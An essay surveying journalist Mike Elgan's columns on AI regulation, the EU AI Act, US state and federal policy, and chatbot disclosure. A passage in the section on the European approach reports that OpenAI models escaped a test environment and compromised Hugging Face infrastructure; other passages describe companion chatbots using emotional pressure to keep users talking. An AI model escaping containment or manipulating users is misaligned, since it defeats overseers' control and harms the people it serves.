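# Mike Elgan on AI regulation and government policy

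## Mike Elgan's work and the AI rules in force since 2022

Mike Elgan is an American technology journalist who writes opinion columns for Computerworld, a trade publication for people who run corporate computer systems, and a newsletter called Machine Society. His subjects include artificial intelligence (AI), AI glasses, virtual reality and the future of work. Some of his writing covers law and government policy: what companies should have to tell people about AI, whether Google may feed other people's work to its AI, and whether anyone can outlaw AI systems far more capable than humans.

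Elgan came to the subject through magazine editing. According to the podcast network TWiT's biography, *Mike Elgan*, he was chief editor of several technology publications, including Windows Magazine, until 2003. He later became the network's news director and hosted its daily program Tech News Today from 2014 to 2015. On his IBM author page, *Mike Elgan*, he says he writes a weekly column for Computerworld and news analysis for the business magazine Fast Company. Computerworld's publisher, Foundry, lists him as a "contributing columnist" on its speaker page, *Mike Elgan*.

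Elgan publishes his own newsletter, *Machine Society*. In its *Machine Society* entry, the newsletter directory Reletter counts 394 issues over six years, at two a week. Some are for paying subscribers only. Elgan also co-hosts *Superintelligent*, a podcast about technology and culture, with Emily Forlini, another technology journalist. None of the biographies mentions legal training or work in government. In *About*, Elgan calls himself a journalist, opinion columnist, author, podcaster and futurist.

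### What an opinion column does

A columnist writing for IT professionals argues a position under their own name. The readers choose software, write rules for staff and are responsible when things go wrong. The columnist tells them how to interpret a new development and often how to respond to it. Reporting and policy research serve different purposes, and the difference matters when the subject is law.

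On March 27, 2026, Computerworld (2026) ran a news article on two panel discussions about AI regulation at a trade show held by chipmaker Nvidia. Nearly all the judgments in the article come from named speakers. For example, William Dunning of the law firm Simmons & Simmons said that lawmakers had not planned for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or for models that update themselves. By contrast, the legal research paper *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) explains to US lawyers how the European law operates and how it fits with related EU laws and institutions.

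A column can skip most of that work. *AI chatbots need 'deception mode'* (2026), which Computerworld published on May 1, starts from an experiment in which Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov of New York University gave 240 adults chatbot answers after delays of two, nine or 20 seconds. Participants generally preferred the slower answers, apparently because they took the delay for thought. The two researchers advised developers to adjust delays to the question. The column treats this advice as a recommendation to mislead users, while conceding that the researchers also warned of undue trust in slow systems. It ends with a proposal for a law: chatbots would have to drop their imitation of human feeling unless the user switched it on. (The copy in circulation has no byline. The closing note says that the writer's son works at the search company Kagi, a disclosure that Elgan also makes on the podcast,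 and Elgan and Forlini link to the column from an episode of May 2026.)

The proposal is a few sentences long, and Elgan doesn't say which legislature should pass the law, who would enforce it, or how a regulator would decide that a joke or a friendly tone counts as a fake human trait. A columnist doesn't have to settle these questions, but the proposal isn't a draft statute. A columnist can do well at finding the weak premise in somebody else's argument. Elgan (2026) does this in a few paragraphs in *The one fatal flaw in Google's 'Lake America' defense*, a blog post about the renaming of Lake Ontario on Google Maps. Google defended itself by saying that its maps follow the official US database of place names. Elgan replied that the database had earned its authority from the professionals who curated it, and lost that authority once a president could overrule them.

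### The pieces on AI law and policy

The table lists the signed pieces that relate to AI law or policy, some only slightly. In the rows from September 2025 to February 2026, each date is the day Elgan linked to the piece from his blog, and the claims come from the one- or two-line descriptions he wrote there.

| Date | Outlet | Title | Main claim or question |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2019 | Fast Company | Uh-oh: Silicon Valley is building a Chinese-style social credit system | US companies increasingly score people's behavior, outside the law |
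| September 28, 2025 | Machine Society | Understanding America's disinformation capitulation | Federal agencies and companies now let foreign disinformation spread |
| September 28, 2025 | Computerworld | It's time to push back against the AI internet | People should demand tools that block AI content |
| December 5, 2025 | Computerworld | Digital twin tech is a double-edged sword | Simulating real people is useful but can damage reputations |
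| January 24, 2026 | Computerworld | Always disclose how you use AI | People should spell out exactly how they use AI |
| January 30, 2026 | Computerworld | Connecting the dots on the 'attachment economy' | Technology companies once wanted attention and now want affection |
| February 6, 2026 | Computerworld | OpenClaw: The AI agent that's got humans taking orders from bots | One programmer's AI agent became a reckless experiment with nobody accountable |
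| May 1, 2026 | Computerworld | AI chatbots need 'deception mode' | A law should make chatbots neutral tools by default |
| May 23, 2026 | Machine Society | Google betrayed the web | Google takes the web's content for its AI and no longer sends traffic back |
| September 23, 2026 | Machine Society | Data centers are theft | Data centers are good, but the construction boom involves theft |
| October 4, 2026 | Machine Society | Let's compete with China on AI social impact | The race for AI supremacy may be the wrong race |
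| October 14, 2026 | Machine Society | Can superintelligent AI be banned? | Why one Midwestern city wants to outlaw superintelligence |

The table is a lopsided sample of Elgan's writing on the subject. He writes a weekly column and a twice-weekly newsletter, which together come to well over a hundred pieces a year. Nothing in the table dates from 2022 to the summer of 2025, when the EU negotiated and passed its AI law, but in a sample like this the gap is not evidence that Elgan ignored the law. The blog notices stop because Elgan announced in February 2026 that he would no longer use the blog to promote his work. An April 2024 article on AI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is excluded because its author is Nadeau (2024), although it appeared on the IBM site where Elgan has his author page.

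Of the twelve pieces, only the "deception mode" column clearly calls for a new statute. The others mostly criticize companies or tell readers and businesses how to behave. In *Google betrayed the web*, Elgan (2026) accuses Google of unilaterally ending a bargain in which websites supplied content in return for visitors. The remedy in the subheading is "a post-Google internet", not a regulation.

Elgan's *Uh-oh*, the oldest piece, is the most explicit about who holds power over whom. It compares China's official scoring of citizens with what US companies were starting to do on their own. Leithauser (2019), writing for criminal defense lawyers, highlighted its main prediction that companies might one day punish most misdemeanors and even some felonies, with enforcement determined "less by the Constitution and legal code, and more by end-user license ...".

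### The EU AI Act

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Kaminski and Selbst call it the world's first omnibus AI regulation, meaning that it covers AI in general rather than a single industry. They trace its structure to European product safety law, which covers goods such as toys and machinery. Under that model, a manufacturer must show that a product meets set requirements before selling it, often by doing its own checks. Public authorities can later inspect the product and order it off the market. The AI Act applies this method to software, with requirements that vary with the risk of the use.

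The top category covers uses that the Act forbids, including manipulation that causes significant harm, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (with exceptions for medical and safety reasons), and social scoring. The ban on scoring covers private companies as well as governments, which brings it close to Elgan's 2019 complaint. But it applies only where the score leads to treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from. A company that closes a customer's account for breaking the company's rules would probably fall outside the ban.

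Below the bans come high-risk uses. Some are on a list in the Act, such as AI for hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, policing and border control. Others are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The company that develops a high-risk system has to

- assess and reduce its risks over its whole life,
- control the quality of its training data (the material from which a model learns),
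- keep technical records and automatic logs,
- design it so that a person can oversee it, and
- test it for accuracy and security.

Companies that use such a system have lighter duties, which include following the instructions and assigning someone competent to oversee it. Dunning's doubt applies to this tier. He told the panel covered by Computerworld that human oversight would be "really challenging" for AI agents, which makes sense because people use agents to avoid approving every step.

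A third group of uses carries only transparency duties. For example, companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and must label deepfakes (realistic AI-made audio, images or video of things that never happened). All other uses, from spam filters to most video games, carry no new obligations.

Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlies ChatGPT. Developers must document these models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that lawmakers wrote the Act's definition of a "serious incident" for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules for models. The definition covers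 death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A model escaping its developer's control might not count if it had not yet caused any of these harms.

The maximum penalty for forbidden uses, according to TechNative's *The EU AI Act*, is €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover. For large companies, the higher figure applies. Most other breaches carry a maximum of €15 million or 3%.

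The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The rules for general-purpose models followed on August 2, 2025, although models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the original timetable, the transparency duties and the rules for listed high-risk uses were due to apply on August 2, 2026, and the rules for AI inside regulated products a year later.

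The technical standards that companies need to comply were late, so in November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products. On March 26, 2026, the European Parliament voted for a delay. When Computerworld reported the vote, the Council, which represents the member governments, had not yet approved the delay, which has no legal effect until both have adopted it. In December 2026, the bans and the model rules therefore apply, and the high-risk duties do too unless the delay became law before August 2.

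### The arrangement in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. *AI Regulation is Coming*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS while the European law was in its final stages, predicted that Congress would not soon pass a broad AI law and that the executive branch would take a patchwork of actions instead. Congress has not passed such a law, but the states have played a larger part than the paper predicted.

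State legislators introduced about 1,500 AI-related measures in the first half of 2026, according to The AI Journal's *When it comes to AI, we need to stop regulating tools* (2026). Most bills never become law, but those that do can have effects far beyond the state, since a company that sells nationwide rarely wants a separate product for California. At the Nvidia panels, Nikki Pope, the company's senior director for AI and legal ethics, said she expected no federal regulation soon. Computerworld reported that she described California as focused on transparency, watermarking and the effects of AI on individuals and groups.

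Older laws fill part of the gap. Federal statutes against deceptive business practices and hiring discrimination apply whether or not the company used AI. So does product liability, mostly state law, which lets injured people sue the maker of a defective product. Pope expected more such lawsuits against AI companies. But courts examine harm after it has happened, while the European method tries to catch defects before a product is sold.

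Presidents can take executive action quickly, and it can be undone just as quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan followed on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 recommended federal actions, over 25 of which named the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to NIST (2026). The agency's main contribution is a method for finding and managing the risks of AI systems, which NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence* describes as voluntary. Some executive action changes little beyond vocabulary. NIST's *Super intelligence* explains that, under an order of September 29, 2026, the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. The change can confuse readers who know the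 new term in its older sense, a machine far beyond human ability.

The unresolved dispute is over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In 2026 the administration published a framework for legislation that, according to The AI Journal, tries to minimize state regulation while advancing the administration's own goals. The framework cannot override state AI laws by itself. Those laws stand unless Congress overrides them, a federal agency does so under authority from Congress, or a court strikes them down.

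Some members of Congress want much stricter rules. Senator Sanders's office has announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI (in the older sense) and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules. The bill has no legal force. The Midwestern city in Elgan's newsletter of October 14, 2026 faces a different problem, because an American city has only the powers its state grants it, and the state can generally take them back.

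## Who should make the rules: the EU, the US or the companies

Elgan often criticizes Google and the Trump administration, but his signed pieces only partly indicate whom he would trust instead. By his own description, they are mostly complaints about the people who hold power over technology, and few discuss who should hold it. Apart from the 2019 column on social credit, they start in September 2025, so we can't tell from them whether his views changed between the Biden and Trump administrations.

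### The European approach

None of the pieces in the table is about the EU AI Act, so we don't know whether Elgan thinks it protects people, holds back products or both. His one clear proposal for a statute, a law making chatbots neutral by default, resembles the Act in method. Like European product safety law, it would set a condition for the product before anyone had proved harm. Elgan can therefore hardly object to the Act's method, though he could still think the Act is badly written.

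The complaint that detailed AI laws age quickly also came up at the Nvidia panels that Computerworld covered. Panelists said that current rules cover interactions between an AI system and a person, and that lawmakers hadn't considered systems that interact with other systems. Elgan's February 2026 column on the AI agent OpenClaw is about a product of roughly this kind.

The panelists have a point, since a duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot does nothing when one agent negotiates with another. But Computerworld's summary of their view, that most recent AI regulations are "already irrelevant", goes too far. Many of the European duties depend on what a company uses AI for, so an agent that screens job applicants still counts as AI for hiring, whether or not lawmakers had agents in mind. The European Commission can also add uses to the high-risk list without a new law, as long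 as they fall within the areas the list already covers.

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, has called for a pause on the Act. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) argues that a pause only delays rigid rules, and that the EU needs ways to track the law's effects and change course. This is a better criticism than the one about age, because the delay that the European Parliament backed would not fix a duty that doesn't suit agents.

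One recent incident counts partly in the EU's favor. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI notes that OpenAI disclosed this to the Commission's AI Office, while recent assessments suggest that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events. But OpenAI also told the public, and the law may not have required the report, given the gap in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

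### Washington and the states

The table offers more evidence on US federal policy, though nothing on Biden's 2023 order. In his September 2025 newsletter on foreign disinformation, Elgan accuses federal agencies and companies of "capitulation", which implies that both should have resisted. In the post about Lake Ontario, he sides with a federal database's curators against the president. Together the two pieces suggest that he wants federal agencies to act and experts to run them. An AI regulator whose findings a president could rewrite wouldn't meet that standard, but this is an inference from pieces on other subjects.

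Elgan doesn't accept every story that embarrasses the administration. In a newsletter issue of October 12, 2026, listed on Reletter, he rejected a claim that Ukrainian strikes had blown up Russian disinformation on social media, a claim that was "making Trump critics happy".

His October 4 issue comes closer to AI policy. Elgan wrote that Washington and Silicon Valley were obsessed with beating China to AI supremacy, and asked, "Is that really the right race?" The title suggests competing on AI's social impact instead. Elgan was questioning the main argument for light regulation. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House sees beating China as an existential priority and is deeply skeptical of regulation. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety".

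Elgan's question doesn't refute the argument about the race. Models that find weaknesses in software are useful to armies and criminals, and a government can reasonably want its own side to have them first. Axios reports that leading American labs want to work with the government to get defensive tools to the people who protect computer systems. But a country can want that lead and also care what AI does to its citizens. The race is a reason to avoid rules that slow the defensive work, but the White House needs a much broader reason to support its position.

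The listed pieces don't take a side on preemption. *The White House has a plan for AI regulation* (Kim, 2026) reported in March that Trump had already signed an executive order to block state rules. MacCleery (2026) writes that the White House, in its framework, asks Congress to override state laws, avoid any new regulatory body and shield developers from liability.

Supporters of preemption argue that state laws conflict. If one state required what another prohibited, no single product could satisfy both. More often one state is stricter, and a company can follow the stricter law everywhere, at some cost. A national standard would solve both problems, but the framework would remove more protection than it added. Minesh Tanna, a lawyer on one of the Nvidia panels, argued that existing law such as product liability would "compensate victims" and deter companies from causing harm. A liability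 shield would weaken that protection. The framework would also rule out state laws and a new regulator, so people would have to rely on older federal statutes and the companies' own promises.

MacCleery attributes federal inaction to a crisis of democracy and rejects the usual excuse that the technology moves too fast for lawmakers without technical expertise. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, at nearly 300 pages, is some evidence that Congress can write detailed rules, but not that it can pass them.

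Cities have less power than states, but at least one has tried to regulate AI. Elgan's newsletter of October 14, 2026 mentioned a Midwestern city that is almost certainly Bloomington, Indiana. Elgan began by claiming a consensus that superintelligent AI "could wipe out humanity", which overstates the agreement, since some prominent researchers dismiss the danger. In November the city's Common Council voted unanimously to prohibit the distribution and deployment of superintelligence, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Mayor Kerry Thomson then vetoed the ordinance but acknowledged the risks of AI, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026).

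The ban was narrower than its name now suggests. Sandweiss (2026) explains in *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* that it covered technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" and of improving itself. Today's chatbots would have stayed legal, whatever federal agencies now call them. The ordinance would have done little to protect residents, because such a machine could harm them from servers in another state. Sandweiss reports that the aim was to prompt action elsewhere, so the publicity, including Elgan's newsletter, had some value.

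### Two items from November 2025

In November 2025 Elgan published "We should kill Chinese kill switches", a newsletter piece about electronics that someone abroad can control remotely. A test in Norway probably prompted it. The public transport operator Ruter found that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could remotely turn off Ruter's new electric buses, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). Ruter promised stricter security requirements and more protection against hacking. Elgan's title instead calls for removing the switches.

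The test showed what Yutong could do, not what it intended. Many manufacturers of connected vehicles keep remote access so that they can update software. Still, a named operator had tested actual buses, and some stories about Chinese equipment have much weaker evidence. In Schneier on Security's *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier discussed a Reuters report that relied on two unnamed people, who said that equipment used with solar panels contained undocumented communication channels. Schneier called the report "short on fact and long on innuendo".

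The writer Cory Doctorow raises a harder objection on his blog, Pluralistic (2025). He argues that the United States already does what Americans fear from China. He cites a Clinton-era law that requires network equipment to give law enforcement access. He also says that Microsoft cut off the email of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, to oblige Trump. (Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the court.) Doctorow calls the American record infinitely worse than the worst speculation about the Chinese company Huawei. He overstates the case, since shutting down a country's power grid would do far more damage than closing one official's account. But he is right that a ban on Chinese switches alone would leave a Norwegian bus operator exposed to everyone else's. A rule that gave buyers control over every remote connection, wherever the manufacturer was based,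 would meet his objection.

In the piece, Elgan asks for action against the power of foreign manufacturers and the government behind them. It is about national security more than AI law, because a bus can have a remote off switch without any AI. The issue is who controls the switch, since he doesn't object to kill switches everywhere. His October 2026 newsletter on superintelligence lists them among the proposed defenses.

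In a social post, also from November 2025, Elgan accused Google of helping the Trump administration pursue immigrants. He presented the government as the threat and Google as its helper. The accusation is strongest if Google gave help that the law didn't require, since it has to obey valid court orders. The post isn't a general position on AI law either, but the two items make it seem unlikely that Elgan would leave technology to the market or trust just any government with it.

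### Companies policing themselves

Elgan often criticizes companies for arrangements they could change on their own, such as Google's bargain with websites or the private scoring in the 2019 column. He has also mocked AI executives. In October 2026, writing about Anthropic's view that AI might be conscious, he joked that its leaders would end up in robes, chanting "before a server rack". The pieces in the table don't discuss voluntary safety commitments.

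Elgan's usual remedies, such as tools that block AI content, work where people have a choice, but a job applicant can't choose the software an employer uses to sort applications.

The US government has tried voluntary commitments under both Biden and Trump. Biden obtained a set from seven companies in July 2023, and companies signed another with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. The order that renamed AI came the same day and, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), left the legal definition unchanged. Davis (2026) wrote in *SESSION_*, a newsletter on technology regulation, that Washington had "changed the name instead of the law".

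The accord has since been given deadlines. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

An outside auditor is better than a company's word, but the companies are due to hire their auditors before they have the standards for the controls that an auditor would presumably check. Hiring the people who judge them is also a conflict of interest, as it is in financial auditing. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress put the auditors of listed companies under a board that could fine or bar them. A voluntary accord can't create a board with those powers.

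Some people in the industry have the opposite worry, that voluntary oversight won't stay voluntary. Trump postponed an executive order on AI, telling reporters it might get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Lawfare, his former AI adviser David Sacks had called Trump that morning, reportedly to pass on the concern that a "voluntary" review system could become licensing in practice. That could happen if large customers came to expect a review, since a company could then hardly refuse one. But anyone who thinks voluntary promises are too weak would welcome that result.

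Breaking a voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as deception. The commission would have a much weaker case against a company that openly withdrew its promise. Elgan's complaint about Google is the second kind of case, because the websites had relied on a bargain that Google was free to end.

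## Rules on disclosure, deepfakes and personal data

Elgan proposed a chatbot law after months of columns advising readers and publishers on the related problem of how to tell human work from AI work. His writing on deepfakes and personal data has mostly consisted of warnings and complaints.

### Disclosure by people who use AI

In September 2025, Elgan called for tools that block AI content and told content companies to make blocking "AI slop" (low-quality machine-made material) their top priority. To identify AI content, these tools must rely either on detection software, which is sometimes wrong, or on disclosure by the person who made it.

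In a January 2026 Computerworld column, *Always disclose how you use AI*, Elgan asked people to disclose their AI use. He points out that some professions already expect this. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, for example, has policies on disclosing AI use in scientific manuscripts. Elgan wants the habit to spread to everyday work, including emails, voicemail and slide presentations, because people increasingly assume that AI made them. He wants to prevent distrust, which affects honest writers too. Another column that month told readers to prove they were human by being themselves, since polished work now suggests AI. That advice may not last, because anyone can tell an AI to write less smoothly.

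All of this is advice to individuals, and Elgan follows it. His "deception mode" column ends with a note that he used Gemini 3 Pro to help check facts and a word processor called Lex to look for typos. Readers learn more from this than from a "Made with AI" label, which could apply even to the use of a grammar checker, because they can distinguish fact-checking with Gemini from letting it write the column.

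But the norm affects only people who are already willing to be honest, so a spammer won't add the note. Readers might start to distrust work without one, which would put some pressure on everyone else but also give people a reason to lie in the note. None of the listed pieces says whether music services should label AI-made songs.

### Chatbots that seem human

Elgan begins his case against humanlike design with the commercial motive behind it. Briefly's *Connecting the dots on the 'attachment economy'* quotes the opening of his January 30, 2026, column, which describes companies competing for a limited supply of human attention. On this view, Meta competes with books and nature walks as well as TikTok. Elgan claims that companies now compete for affection too.

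Computerworld's *The attachment economy is now coming to your desk* applies the idea to companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Talkie AI, which fake human characteristics to earn subscription revenue, and to physical robots such as Casio's Moflin. Users who become attached to a product may keep paying for it even if it does them no good.

In a blog post of April 3, 2026, about people he had seen "captured" by chatbots or AI slop, Elgan again offered advice, asking his friends to hold on to their individuality and sanity. Four weeks later, he called for a law in *AI chatbots need 'deception mode'*.

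Jesse Gray, a bioethicist at Ghent University, proposed a "deception mode" for psychotherapy chatbots. Elgan would extend it to chatbots in general and require users to switch on the humanlike qualities again each time. He thinks the name would do even more good than the consent, because it reminds people that the warmth comes from software. Extending the idea beyond therapy is a big step, though. Patients are used to giving informed consent and have much more at stake than somebody who wants a recipe, who would get the same switch.

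The evidence for so broad a law is mixed. The column cites the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, published in July 2024, in which roughly 20% of US adults believed that some AI systems were sentient. The survey doesn't show that a friendly tone convinced them or that the belief harmed them. The column also cites Marlynn Wei, a psychiatrist, who told a congressional hearing in November 2025 that five out of six AI companion bots use emotional pressure to keep users in conversations. Her testimony is more relevant because it describes a practice that a law can forbid.

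Elgan is certain that chatbots have no feelings, and using the word "deception" would write that certainty into the statute. Anthropic is less sure, as he complained in October. But the rule doesn't depend on settling the question, because a chatbot that did nothing between two conversations can't truthfully say that it missed the user.

### One companion chatbot under two laws

Suppose an adult who has subscribed to Replika for a year opens it after a bad day at work. The chatbot says it missed her, asks about the boss she complained about last week and jokes about him.

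Most US disclosure laws would hardly affect this. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) counted at least six states that enacted chatbot laws that year. Some address consumer deception in general, while others cover mental health bots, companions or chatbots that talk to children. According to DLA Piper (2026), Maine requires a business to tell consumers they aren't dealing with a human if its bot might mislead them into thinking they are. The Replika subscriber isn't misled, because she knows she is paying for software.

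California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, comes closer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to BGR's *California's Latest AI Law*, chatbots must tell users that they are "artificially generated and not human". For adults, the statute requires this only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Replika may therefore not have to tell this subscriber.

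If a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell her that she is talking to an AI. In a long conversation, it must repeat the reminder at least every three hours and suggest a break. Companies must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and users can sue if a violation injures them. Chatbots may still tell users "I missed you."

SB 243's notice helps people who think they are talking to a human, while Elgan wants to help people who know they are talking to a machine but think it cares.

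Under his rule, the app would open as a plain tool, without the claim to have missed her, the joke or the warm tone. It is less clear whether it would still ask about her boss. The column lists remembering personal details among the techniques that make AI seem human, but its examples of what the law would switch off are empathy, humor, tone personalization and lies about feelings, and a neutral tool can usefully remember things. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover a natural voice or a face on the screen.

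A subscriber to a companion app would presumably press the button and get everything back. The biggest gap in the proposal is that the rule puts no limit on what the chatbot does after that. If she tries to log off and it pleads with her to stay, the company can say she agreed to it. Agreeing to a warm tone doesn't mean agreeing to manipulation, and a better law would forbid the pleading in either mode.

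The rule would also cover harmless cases, such as a shop's chatbot that fakes regret by saying it's genuinely sorry about a late parcel. SB 243 exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service. Elgan mentions no exemption, so the shop would have to make its bot curt or offer customers a deception button.

Even a perfectly drafted notice might not work, because people can get attached to something they know is a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Elgan's own view supports this objection. He said in a 2026 interview with the podcaster John Koetsier, *Is AI killing jobs or are CEOs using it as an excuse?*, that people are "hardwired to expect that anything that talks is a person". If so, a warning on a button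 is weak protection, and someone who presses the button every evening will soon stop reading the warning.

A partial reply is that the rule changes the product as well as the notice. Anyone who never presses the button gets a chatbot that doesn't claim to feel, and people often leave default settings alone. That could help an office worker who would otherwise drift into confiding in a general-purpose chatbot. It would help subscribers to companion apps least, and it might hurt some of them. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users grieved as if they had lost a partner. A companion that stopped expressing feelings at the start of every session could cause a milder form of that distress each day.

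Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* similarly argues that chatbots should be less humanlike by default, but adds that a companion AI can give emotional support without saying "I also feel that way sometimes." A law could forbid only such claims to have feelings and still allow jokes and politeness. A regulator could check transcripts for violations, which is hard to do for warmth. This would be a better law than Elgan's, although people could still become attached to a chatbot that never claims to care about them.

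### Deepfakes and digital twins

Elgan does not call for criminal penalties for deepfakes, or for duties on the platforms that carry them, in any of the listed pieces. He has paid more attention to simulations of real people that businesses find useful, and he has become more cautious about them.

Elgan (2024), in *Why you’ll soon have a digital clone of your own*, predicted that digital "people" would soon be commonplace in business, citing examples such as Lil Miquela, a computer-generated influencer worth millions of dollars. By December 2025 he was warning companies about "digital twins", simulations that stand in for particular people or groups. He wrote that people tend to object when a twin represents the views of leaders, celebrities, customers or the public, because they want to deal with the real person and to be asked for their own views. He names damage to reputation as the harm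 and advises companies to use the technology carefully, though he allows that attitudes might change.

A legal version of asking first would be a likeness right, which gives people control over copies of their own face, voice or body. Elgan doesn't propose one in the listed pieces. Denmark did in 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) describes the Danish right as a relative of copyright and, writing on March 26, 2026, expected it to enter into force on March 31. (That was a forecast, and we can't confirm that it came true.)

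The Danish right would only partly address Elgan's worry. According to Mila's *Protecting Humans in the Age of Deepfakes*, the right's definition excludes clearly labeled deepfakes, as well as satire and social criticism unless the fake is misinformation that poses a serious threat. Under that right alone, a company could use a labeled video twin of a celebrity without asking the celebrity. A right over face and voice also wouldn't cover a simulated customer that consists only of predicted opinions, which is one of the uses Elgan says people dislike.

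Wolters Kluwer's *Deepfake bills in Denmark and the Netherlands* objects to the whole approach because intellectual property rights exist to create markets, so a likeness right of this kind encourages people to license their faces. A celebrity could profit from that, but an unknown actor might have to give up control of their likeness to get a part. The draft Dutch bill bans wholesale transfers of the right but exempts deepfakes commissioned by film and record producers, where the actor would most need protection.

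In blog posts from February and March 2026, Elgan advised readers to guard against false material in general by choosing trustworthy news outlets and following them through an RSS reader, a program that collects new articles without a social network's algorithm. This would keep many fakes away from a careful reader, but it does little for the person shown in a fake, who can't choose what other people watch.

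It may not even be enough for the viewer. In December 2025, Elgan linked to a newsletter issue about Chinese parents who use AI to shame their adult children into marriage. Its title says that AI slop "bypasses reason". If so, a viewer can doubt a video and still feel ashamed, and a label wouldn't help much either.

### Training data and recording devices

Elgan's main complaint about the use of published work is that Google broke its bargain with websites. He also mentions online writing being "hoovered up as training data" in a February 2026 post praising blogs, but his complaint there is that AI output reads like groupthink. He doesn't say in that post that AI companies should have asked for permission or paid.

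In March Elgan argued that AI will never write well because it has no life experience to draw on. This weakens one argument for paying writers. US courts consider, among other things, whether copying harms the market for the original when they decide if it is fair use, which needs no permission, and a machine that can't write well is a poor substitute for a good writer. Elgan's complaint about Google still holds, because a website can lose visitors to an AI answer that is dull but good enough.

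The closest he comes to a privacy rule is deception mode. The column cites a report by the technology group Okoone that people are less guarded with chatbots that fake empathy and routinely share secrets and personal data with them. A neutral chatbot might lead the Replika subscriber to say less. But the company could still keep and use whatever she did say, so a limit on how long it may store conversations would protect her better.

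A September 2025 episode of *Superintelligent* covered Meta's Ray-Ban Display smart glasses. In his summary, Elgan wrote that the glasses raise big questions about privacy, social acceptability and whether the market will take off. He doesn't propose a rule there for Meta or for wearers, and he takes no position on face recognition in the listed pieces. The people who most need protection are bystanders, who didn't choose the product, just as job applicants don't choose hiring software.
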